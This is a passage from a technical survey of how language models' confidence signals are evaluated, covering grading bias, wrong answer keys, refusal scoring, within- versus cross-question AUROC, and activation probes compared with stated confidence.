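Santilli and colleagues recommend using models to grade answers where possible. The grading models agreed best with people and depended least on answer length, and their verdicts either needed no threshold or were not very sensitive to it. The researchers also warn that a grading model could share biases with the confidence measure it helps to test, particularly if the same model produces both the labels and the confidence scores.

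Expressions of doubt in an answer can affect its grade, so stated confidence is a likely source of grading bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of right answers in their neutral form and 73.7% in their hedged form. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but GPT-4 Turbo did not become stricter. People graded neutral answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged answers with 87.0%. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar preference in simulated job interviews, where language models gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61.

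This bias makes hedging look more informative than it is. Suppose a model hedges 20 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones, so hedging is unrelated to correctness. If the grader marks a fifth of the hedged right answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the AUROC of hedging rises from 0.50 to 0.53. If it marks half of them as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.58. The effect is modest at this rate of hedging, and newer graders may be less biased than these models from 2024 and earlier. Researchers can largely avoid the bias by removing hedges and confidence statements from the text before grading.

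Gaps in the references can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were labeled incorrect in EVOUNA but that their own graders judged right. On a scale from 0 to 1, grading models given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Those also given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Grading models can also grade the same answer differently from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest calculating AUROC separately with several grading models and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four graders roughly halved the random variation. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a tendency to mark hedged answers incorrect.

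### Wrong answer keys

A multiple-choice answer is graded correct if it matches the answer key, but the key can be wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as unclear wording, more than one right option or a wrong key. The share varies greatly by subject. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error and 33% had a wrong key. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), such errors can spread because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the labels.

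A model that knows the right answer will often be confident in it, so a wrong answer key makes a confident right answer look like a confident error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found several cases in a small audit of TriviaQA. One key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the grading program rejected the right answer, eight. It also rejected "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell".

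The researchers inspected every apparent error that two models made on 100 questions. Four of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors were right answers, and another was on a disputed question, which the researchers dropped. These corrections raised its accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. Three of Claude Sonnet 5's 12 were right answers, and its accuracy rose from 88% to 91.9%. After the corrections, DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956. The formula above implies that it would have been about 0.82 with the original labels, if the four mislabeled answers had typical scores for right answers. However, nobody rechecked the answers already marked correct.

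Corrections can have a larger effect on harder tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They judged 668 sound as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table covers the text-only questions for which they changed the question or the answer key. Calibration error here is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

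| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 74 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 70 | 28 |

Calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as we would expect if the models' confidence hardly changed and many answers marked wrong had been right. Where the reviewers corrected the question text, mean confidence rose by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

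We can't attribute the whole improvement to wrong keys, because the models sometimes answered a clearer version of the question the second time. The reviewers also treated disagreement between strong models and the key as a reason to recheck a question, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them. The effect was smaller on the full test, where GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36. The models were still overconfident after the corrections, but much less than they had appeared under the original keys.

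### Refusals

A refusal to answer is neither right nor wrong, but accuracy-based benchmarks usually score it zero, the same as an error. In a confidence study, how refusals are handled can affect the results more than which confidence signal is used.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other ten. Its confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.75 on the 90 answers. If the researcher counts refusals as wrong and each has a confidence of 0, the ten refusals rank below every correct answer and AUROC rises to (20 × 0.75 + 10 × 1) / 30 = 0.83. If the model instead reports very high confidence in its decision to refuse, the refusals could rank above every correct answer, and AUROC would fall to 15/30 = 0.50.

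Models interpret the request in both ways. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test in which 14 models were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no real answer. Across models, 7% to 80% of refusals were followed by exactly 0. Some models often wrote values such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to refuse. The study calculated calibration only from real answers, since the score and the label would otherwise refer to different things.

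Dropping refusals leaves only attempted answers in the correct and incorrect groups, but it also changes which questions count. A model that refuses when it is unsure removes many of its own low-confidence errors, leaving mostly confident ones. Its AUROC may then be lower than that of a model that always guesses and gives its guesses low confidence, even though refusing spared users the wrong answers. In the example, accuracy rises from 70% to 78% because the denominator shrinks to 90. Readers need the refusal rate to interpret either AUROC or accuracy.

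*ConfidenceBench* (2026) takes a third approach. On questions with four options, it scores every refusal at a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing right. This keeps all the questions in the comparison, but the researcher supplies the confidence for each refusal. Most refusals came from a few model families and were on questions about the text of published works, with models often citing copyright as the reason. For those questions, the 25% is weak evidence of what the model knew.

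In the second test by Feng and colleagues, the conclusion about the scores chosen with exact-match labels depended on how refusals were counted. When the researchers counted 32 refusals as failures, the loss from using those scores grew from 0.017 to 0.051, and the interval around that loss no longer included zero.

### Partly correct answers

An answer can also be incomplete or less precise than the reference. In the hedging study, one question was when jelly beans became associated with Easter, and the reference answers gave the 1930s. Human grading counted "the early 20th century" as correct, but exact match and containment would both mark it wrong.

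A yes-or-no label forces such answers into one group or the other, and, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, loses nuance. Suppose a model gives 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 partly correct answers. Right answers score above wrong ones in 80% of pairs. Partly correct answers tend to score in between, so they lose to right answers in 65% of pairs and beat wrong ones in 65%. Then AUROC is

- 0.80 if the researcher drops the partly correct answers
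- (30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.65) / 40 = 0.76 if they count as wrong
- (60 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.65) / 70 = 0.78 if they count as right

Middling confidence is reasonable for a partly correct answer, but it increases the overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, whichever label the answer gets. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two labels by using the Brier score, which also works with a label such as 0.6. The grader that Feng and colleagues built gives partial credit when the facts it retrieves are not enough to decide whether an answer is correct. It gives 0.6 to an answer that supplies only some of the requested items and 0.85 to one that is merely less specific than the reference answer.

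## How mixing questions changes the apparent separation

A study usually calculates one AUROC over answers to many different questions. A model can score well on this pooled AUROC by giving low confidence on questions it often gets wrong, or to the particular answers that are wrong. The pooled figure doesn't show which of these abilities the model has.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the problem with two questions and ten responses to each:

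| | Confidence of every response | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard question | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Together, the 20 responses make 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The correct response has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 18 and the lower score in one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. We can use the scores to identify the easier question, but not to choose among the responses to either question.

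This can happen even when scores are well calibrated. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues described earlier, all the answers to a question also had the same confidence, and the scores were almost perfectly calibrated.

### Why comparisons within a question barely count

Zhou and colleagues split the pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

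N_same is the number of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs that the signal ranks correctly, with ties counting half. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs in which the two responses answer different questions.

Same-question pairs are rare, making up at most 1/Q of all correct–incorrect pairs when a test has Q questions with equally many responses to each. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. For one of their signals, A_same averaged 0.583, A_diff averaged 0.801, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. If A_diff stayed the same, raising A_same from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation) would move the pooled AUROC only from about 0.798 to 0.803.

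Many studies collect only one response per question, so they can't compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Some signals couldn't separate such answers anyway, because they give one score per question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* reports within-question results for only three detectors of false answers, because its other methods are of this kind and always have a within-question AUROC of 50%.

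A signal can even predict correctness from the form of the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a detector may learn to predict a correct answer whenever a question has only two options. This can raise the pooled AUROC even if the detector uses no information about the answer.

### Measuring the two abilities separately

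Within-question discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct responses above incorrect ones for the same question. Zhou and colleagues calculate an AUROC for each question that has both correct and incorrect responses, then average the AUROCs with equal weight.

Cross-question discrimination is how well a signal ranks questions by how often the model answers them correctly. For each question q, the researchers calculate the mean score S̄ and the share r of correct responses. They then compare all pairs of questions with different shares:

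cross-question discrimination = P(S̄_q > S̄_q′ | r_q > r_q′) + ½ P(S̄_q = S̄_q′ | r_q > r_q′)

Statisticians call this a concordance index, and it has the same scale as AUROC. In the example above, cross-question discrimination is 1 and within-question discrimination is 0.5.

The study tested five reasoning models on two 30-problem editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered each question 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses.

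The researchers calculated four certainty scores from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged each score over the whole response. One was the DeepConf score described earlier. The others were negative entropy, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the logit gap, which is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth. These are the results for the logit gap, averaged over the benchmarks:

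| Model | Within-question | Cross-question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Cross-question discrimination was higher than within-question discrimination in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34. Negative entropy and the top token's log-probability did worse than the logit gap on both measures, averaging about 0.53 within questions and 0.66 across them.

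The comparison favors the cross-question measure in two ways. A mean over hundreds of responses is less noisy than the score of a single response. The cross-question measure also includes questions that the model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart. When the researchers kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, cross-question discrimination for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666. That was still 0.051 higher than within-question discrimination, but the interval for the difference included zero. For Gemma 4 26B, discrimination was instead lower across questions (0.498) than within them (0.568).

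When all the questions are of medium difficulty, certainty scores may not predict difficulty much better than they predict whether an answer is correct. But ordinary test sets also contain very easy and very hard questions, which raise the pooled AUROC.

Stated confidence also separates right from wrong answers less well when the answers are to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 over all answers pooled together but 0.639 within questions. For a smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 0.669 and 0.585. Across all four datasets, within-question AUROC was 0.596 for Qwen and 0.544 for Ministral. Scoring each answer by how often it appeared among the ten samples gave higher within-question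 AUROCs, 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral.

Stated confidence carries information beyond the general type of task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's confidence from its success rate on 50 past tasks that were similar and on which it had stated a similar confidence. When they left stated confidence out of the matching, average AUROC fell by about 0.08 on reasoning tasks and 0.12 on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. But stated confidence may have helped by giving a finer estimate of each task's difficulty, so this result doesn't show that stated confidence can rank several answers to the same question.

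### Where in the response the information appears

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the logit gap over the first or last 1,000 tokens of each response:

| Part of the response | Within-question | Cross-question |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank questions almost as well as the whole response does. The first 100 tokens give a cross-question figure of 0.578, and the first 500 give 0.691. But the first 1,000 tokens contain no information about which responses to a question are correct, probably because the model begins with the same problem each time and hasn't yet made the choices that lead to different answers.

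Information about the individual response is more concentrated near its end. The last 5% of the response had the highest within-question figure of the windows tested, 0.651. Removing the final answer's tokens from the last 1,000 tokens left the result almost unchanged, at 0.628, so it doesn't depend on them. Trace length may contribute to these figures, as it did in Mallappa's audit of trace confidence.

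Some differences in confidence between questions come from the mix of words and numbers in the responses. The mean logit gap was 23.1 for tokens that contain digits and 14.6 for ordinary words, so responses with many numbers tend to look more certain. When the researchers gave words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight, cross-question discrimination rose for all five models and within-question discrimination rose for four.

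### Which uses need which ability

Cross-question discrimination is enough for decisions about a whole question, such as whether to send it to a stronger model or how many responses to sample. Within-question discrimination matters when a system has to choose among several responses or weight their votes. It also matters in reinforcement learning that rewards the more confident responses to a question, because without it, training rewards right and wrong responses alike.

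A system that gives one answer per question and passes doubtful ones to a person can benefit from both abilities. The pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for such a system, as long as the test has the same mix of questions as real use.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested how well different signals work for confidence-weighted voting. They used nine models and four reasoning datasets, and compared a weighted vote of ten responses with a plain majority vote:

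| Signal | ECE after temperature scaling | Within-question discrimination | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token confidence of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The saving of 46% means that a plain vote needed 18.6 responses on average to match a weighted vote of ten. The best-calibrated signal saved the least, while within-question discrimination ranked the four signals in the same order as their savings. (Their printed formula gives no points for ties, but a signal with only two values could hardly reach 52.2% that way, so they probably counted ties as half.)

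However, good ranking within a question doesn't guarantee a correct vote. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four wrong responses that give the same answer and score 1 each, and one correct response that scores 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer wins the vote 4 to 2.

They also built a system that uses early and late certainty for different decisions. It samples responses until 32 have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 in total. It then weights each response's vote by its rank on the logit gap over its last 500 tokens.

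| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote of 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early certainty sets the number of responses, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| The same, with votes weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The paper emphasizes a token saving of 82.4% compared with generating 256 responses. A plain vote of 32 responses, which needs no certainty score, uses even fewer tokens and is only slightly less accurate. Using early certainty to set the number of responses added 0.17 percentage points to the accuracy of that plain vote and used 41% more tokens. Weighting the votes by late certainty added another 1.10 points without using more tokens. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the weaker, within-question information.

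### Mixing subjects

Pooling subjects can also hide good discrimination. Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and 100 mathematics questions:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 90 with confidence 0.80 | 10 with confidence 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 50 with confidence 0.95 | 50 with confidence 0.90 |

The model ranks its answers perfectly within each subject, so AUROC is 1 in each. But it is too confident in mathematics compared with law, so the 90 correct law answers score below the 50 incorrect mathematics answers, and AUROC for the pooled data falls to 3,900 / 8,400 = 0.46.

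Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, compared subjects across 33 models. The models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC over all of a model's answers ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are the averages over the models for each group:

| Subjects | Mean AUROC |
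|---|---|
| Applied and professional, such as law and medicine | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

A model's overall AUROC can be higher or lower than its average AUROC across the six groups. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649 overall and averaged 0.695 across the groups, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall and averaged 0.657.

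The applied subjects' lead seems solid for these questions. They ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the data and were significantly ahead of every group except factual recall. Difficulty doesn't explain the lead in any simple way, since the models had their lowest average accuracy on the applied questions. Cacioli suggests that these answers depend on specific knowledge that a model either has or lacks, whereas a plausible chain of formal reasoning can end in a wrong answer. The Atlas doesn't test this explanation.

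The flawed MMLU questions described earlier might account for some of the differences between subjects. Opus 4.6 got 74 of the 1,500 questions wrong according to the answer key, which is fewer than the roughly 97 that would be flawed at the rate Gema and colleagues estimated. Some of the 74 answers marked wrong may therefore be right.

### Too few errors for individual profiles

The Atlas also gives each model a profile of six AUROCs, one per subject group, but these profiles are unreliable because accurate models make few errors. The 198 combinations of model and subject group have a median of 20 errors, and 28 have fewer than ten. With 20 errors, each one determines a twentieth of the AUROC. The 95% intervals have a median width of 0.20, about twice the difference between the best and worst groups in the table above.

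To check the profiles, Cacioli randomly split the questions in half and calculated each model's six AUROCs on each half. The median correlation between a model's two profiles was only 0.16. The models' overall AUROCs were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves.

A rerun of one model, GLM-5, showed the same instability. On the 598 questions common to both runs, 98.5% of its answers received the same correctness label, but its overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. Its AUROC for natural science rose from 0.555 to 0.709, based on three errors in one run and four in the other.

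A narrow interval can be misleading when there are few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, and Cacioli concludes from the intervals that sampling noise can't explain the difference. But the science AUROC is based on only seven errors, and its interval runs from 0.470 to 0.497. This result would occur if all seven errors and 97% of the correct answers had the model's highest confidence value. Resampling could then never produce a low-confidence error, so the interval would be too narrow. One more error with lower confidence than every correct answer would raise the AUROC to about 0.55.

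The same caution applies to unusually good results. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.932 for detecting false answers to commonsense questions, but only five of the 200 answers were false.

### How the incorrect group changes as models improve

When a new model has a higher AUROC than its predecessor, the two values are calculated from different sets of errors. The new model may assign lower confidence to its errors, or it may have stopped making the errors that were hardest to detect.

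Suppose an older model makes 100 errors. Eighty have the same distribution of confidence scores as its correct answers, and the other 20 have lower scores than every correct answer. AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. If a newer model answers 70 of those 80 questions correctly and nothing else changes, 10 errors from the first group and all 20 low-confidence errors remain. AUROC rises to (10 × 0.5 + 20 × 1) / 30 = 0.83, even though the newer model is just as confident as the older one in every remaining error.

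Cacioli looked for both kinds of change by checking how a model's successor did on the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

| | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.565 to 0.771 | 0.708 to 0.798 |
| Confident errors of the older model | 321 | 80 |
| Share the newer model answered correctly | 82.6% | 35.0% |
| Mean change in confidence on the rest | −2.7 | −7.9 |

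The main change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was fewer errors. Gemma 4 was still confident when it was wrong, with a mean confidence of 90.8 on 32 questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly and Gemma 4 got wrong. But fewer errors probably don't fully explain its AUROC, which would be 0.5 if it were as confident in all its remaining errors as in its correct answers.

Opus 4.5 fixed a smaller share of the confident errors, but mean confidence on those that remained fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Cacioli describes this as better monitoring. Choosing questions on which the older model was overconfident could by itself make the newer model look more cautious, but confidence barely changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 when questions were chosen the same way.

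Opus 4.5's mean confidence also fell on the questions it now got right, from 85.7 to 77.9. The drop was almost the same whether its new answer was right or wrong. This suggests that Opus 4.5 became better at recognizing questions that are hard for it (cross-question discrimination). It is weaker evidence that the model became better at recognizing its own wrong answers.

The difference matters to anyone setting a confidence threshold. Users of Gemma 4 get fewer wrong answers than before, but a threshold of 80 would probably let most of the remaining ones through. Opus 4.7 had a mean confidence of only 71.5 on the questions it got wrong but Opus 4.1 had answered correctly, so the same threshold could catch many of those errors.

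### A false profile created by missing values

The first version of the Atlas described GPT-oss-120B as an anomaly. Its confidence varied more than that of any other model, but its AUROC was only 0.530. Cacioli later found that the program extracting the confidence values had entered 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which produced 980 of the 1,500 values. The model never gave a confidence of 50. On the 518 usable responses, its AUROC was 0.800.

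The default value of 50 hid the model's discrimination. Accuracy was about 90% with or without a stated number, so the program entered 50 for about 65% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. AUROC compares pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect answer. If nearly all the genuine values were above 50, then in pairs with one missing value, the answer with the genuine value almost always scored higher, and it was equally likely to be the correct or the incorrect one. Pairs with two missing values were ties. Only pairs with two genuine values, about 12% of the total, could move the AUROC away from 0.5. The AUROC for those pairs was 0.80, so the expected overall AUROC is 0.5 + 0.12 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.54, close to the 0.530 in the first version.

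The error also affected a comparison between models. The smaller GPT-oss-20B had an AUROC of 0.793, and Cacioli first concluded from its apparent lead that how developers train a model matters more than its size. Cacioli withdrew that conclusion and now recommends that researchers report how many values are missing for each model and leave the missing values out of the analysis.

Excluding the missing values doesn't fully fix the data for GPT-oss-120B. Between 59% (natural science) and 74% (factual recall) of its values were missing, so the remaining answers are not a random sample of the test. The model's new AUROC for formal reasoning is 0.515, but it is based on only two wrong answers and has an interval from 0.128 to 0.918.

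## What the model's activations show about confidence and correctness

Right and wrong answers can get similar confidence scores for two reasons. The model may lack information that would separate them, or it may have the information but state a confidence score that doesn't reflect it. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out which. Both seem to happen, and how often each occurs depends on the model and the questions.

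### Activations, probes, ablation and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer passes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, to the next layer, which adds to them. Within the layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks transform the information at a single token.

A linear probe is a formula that turns activations h₁ to h_d into a score:

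probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Researchers train a probe by choosing the weights that best predict a label, such as whether the answer was correct, and then test it on other answers. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value, such as its average over other prompts. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. If stated confidence then changes, the component or direction affects it.

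### Probes and output signals on the same answers

Cacioli fitted probes to Gemma 3 4B before training it to state lower confidence on hard questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports similar comparisons for forecasts of news events and for competition mathematics. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Model and task | Probe | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
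| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.805 | 0.554 | 0.701 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | – |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | – | 0.752 |

Gemma's activations contained information that its stated confidence left out. The 0.805 comes from the last layer at the last token of the answer, and other positions gave values between 0.619 and 0.837. Cacioli's later training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.77, so stated confidence can reflect much more of this information than it normally does.

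The probe's lead is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash. Some of the GLM models' reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which a probe could detect. Without those responses, the lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

For Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained to forecast, the probe ranked answers no better than stated confidence did. The probe had a lower ECE (0.044 against 0.093), but the comparison was uneven because the probe was trained on correctness labels and the stated confidence had not been recalibrated. In a mathematics test on a version of Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next-best signal.

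A probe's advantage also depends on the output signal it is compared with. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested four models on medical questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of agreement among repeated answers, and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy. Compared with the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer, the probe's AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.05 higher in the two smaller models and roughly equal in the two larger ones.

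*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three recalibrated confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, was 0.032 for stated confidence, 0.052 for a probe of the model's activations and 0.064 for agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but mainly because it stayed close to the base rate, much like a constant score. The probe had higher resolution than stated confidence even though it was trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers disagreed, not whether they were correct.

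### Whether a probe reads the answer or the question

Some of these probes mostly measure how hard a question is. The medical probe read the activations before the model wrote its answer, so it gave each question one score and couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Much the same seems true of Eternis-Forecaster, where probes that read the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the probe that read most of the reasoning.

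A probe may respond only to a question's topic or wording. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier given only the question's words. At the first layer where the probe was useful, often layer 1 or 2, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual dataset. Probes at deeper layers beat the word classifier in all 11, but the researchers had kept only combinations in which a probe on at least one layer beat it.

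### Transfer to new datasets

If a probe detects a general signal of correctness, it should also work on questions unlike those in its training set. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 kinds of internal signal and seven datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labeled answers were enough for most of the benefit.

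Probes had a lower AUROC when tested on another dataset of the same type as their training set, and a lower one still on a different type of task, such as when a probe trained on trivia was tested on multiple choice. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Compact summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their performance than raw activations did, which suggests that probes on raw activations partly learn features of their training set.

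Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on short answers to factual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best probes were competitive on average with methods that need no training, but several combinations of signal and subject performed close to chance. Correctness labels from a grading model produced better probes than labels based on word overlap.

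Some probes still work on data from new sources. The Qwen3-8B probe was trained on one set of mathematics problems and scored the 0.894 shown in the table on problems from other competitions. The forecasting probe was less well calibrated on new sources, with an ECE of 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, but it was still better calibrated than stated confidence on both.

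### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another predicted the model's stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating.

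In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine similarity between the weights of the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were almost perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions can still carry related information. If two activations tend to rise together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine similarity of 0 but give similar scores. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the ten best directions for confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of directions was 0.40. These results suggest that stated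 confidence and accuracy share only a little information in these models.

Asking for a rating and a solution in one prompt seemed to worsen the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The cosine similarity between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy was as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt, but rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reasoning text can't be the cause.

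The researchers then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they used the probe to set a target rating and steered the model along the confidence direction by the amount that should produce that rating on average. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

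This is good evidence that the direction controls stated confidence. But the information about accuracy came from the probe, which was trained on labeled answers, and an operator could report the probe's estimate directly. Miao and Ungar also compared average ratings with each question's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the ratings better separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

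### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Stated confidence may track whether a model will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence in a separate step. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or abstained with "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention abstaining.

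For each signal, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting the decision and another for predicting correctness. The difference between them is the decision–truth gap. These are the results for four models that wrote no reasoning, on two datasets:

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
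| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0–100 scale excludes one case in which more than 98% of the ratings were 100. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, while token confidence usually predicted both about equally well. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 cases, and the median gap across all cases was 0.16.

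Kumaran also fitted two probes to Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) had earlier linked activations at this position to the confidence rating that follows. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model hadn't yet seen that option. The other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01, and Gemma 3 27B showed the same broad pattern.

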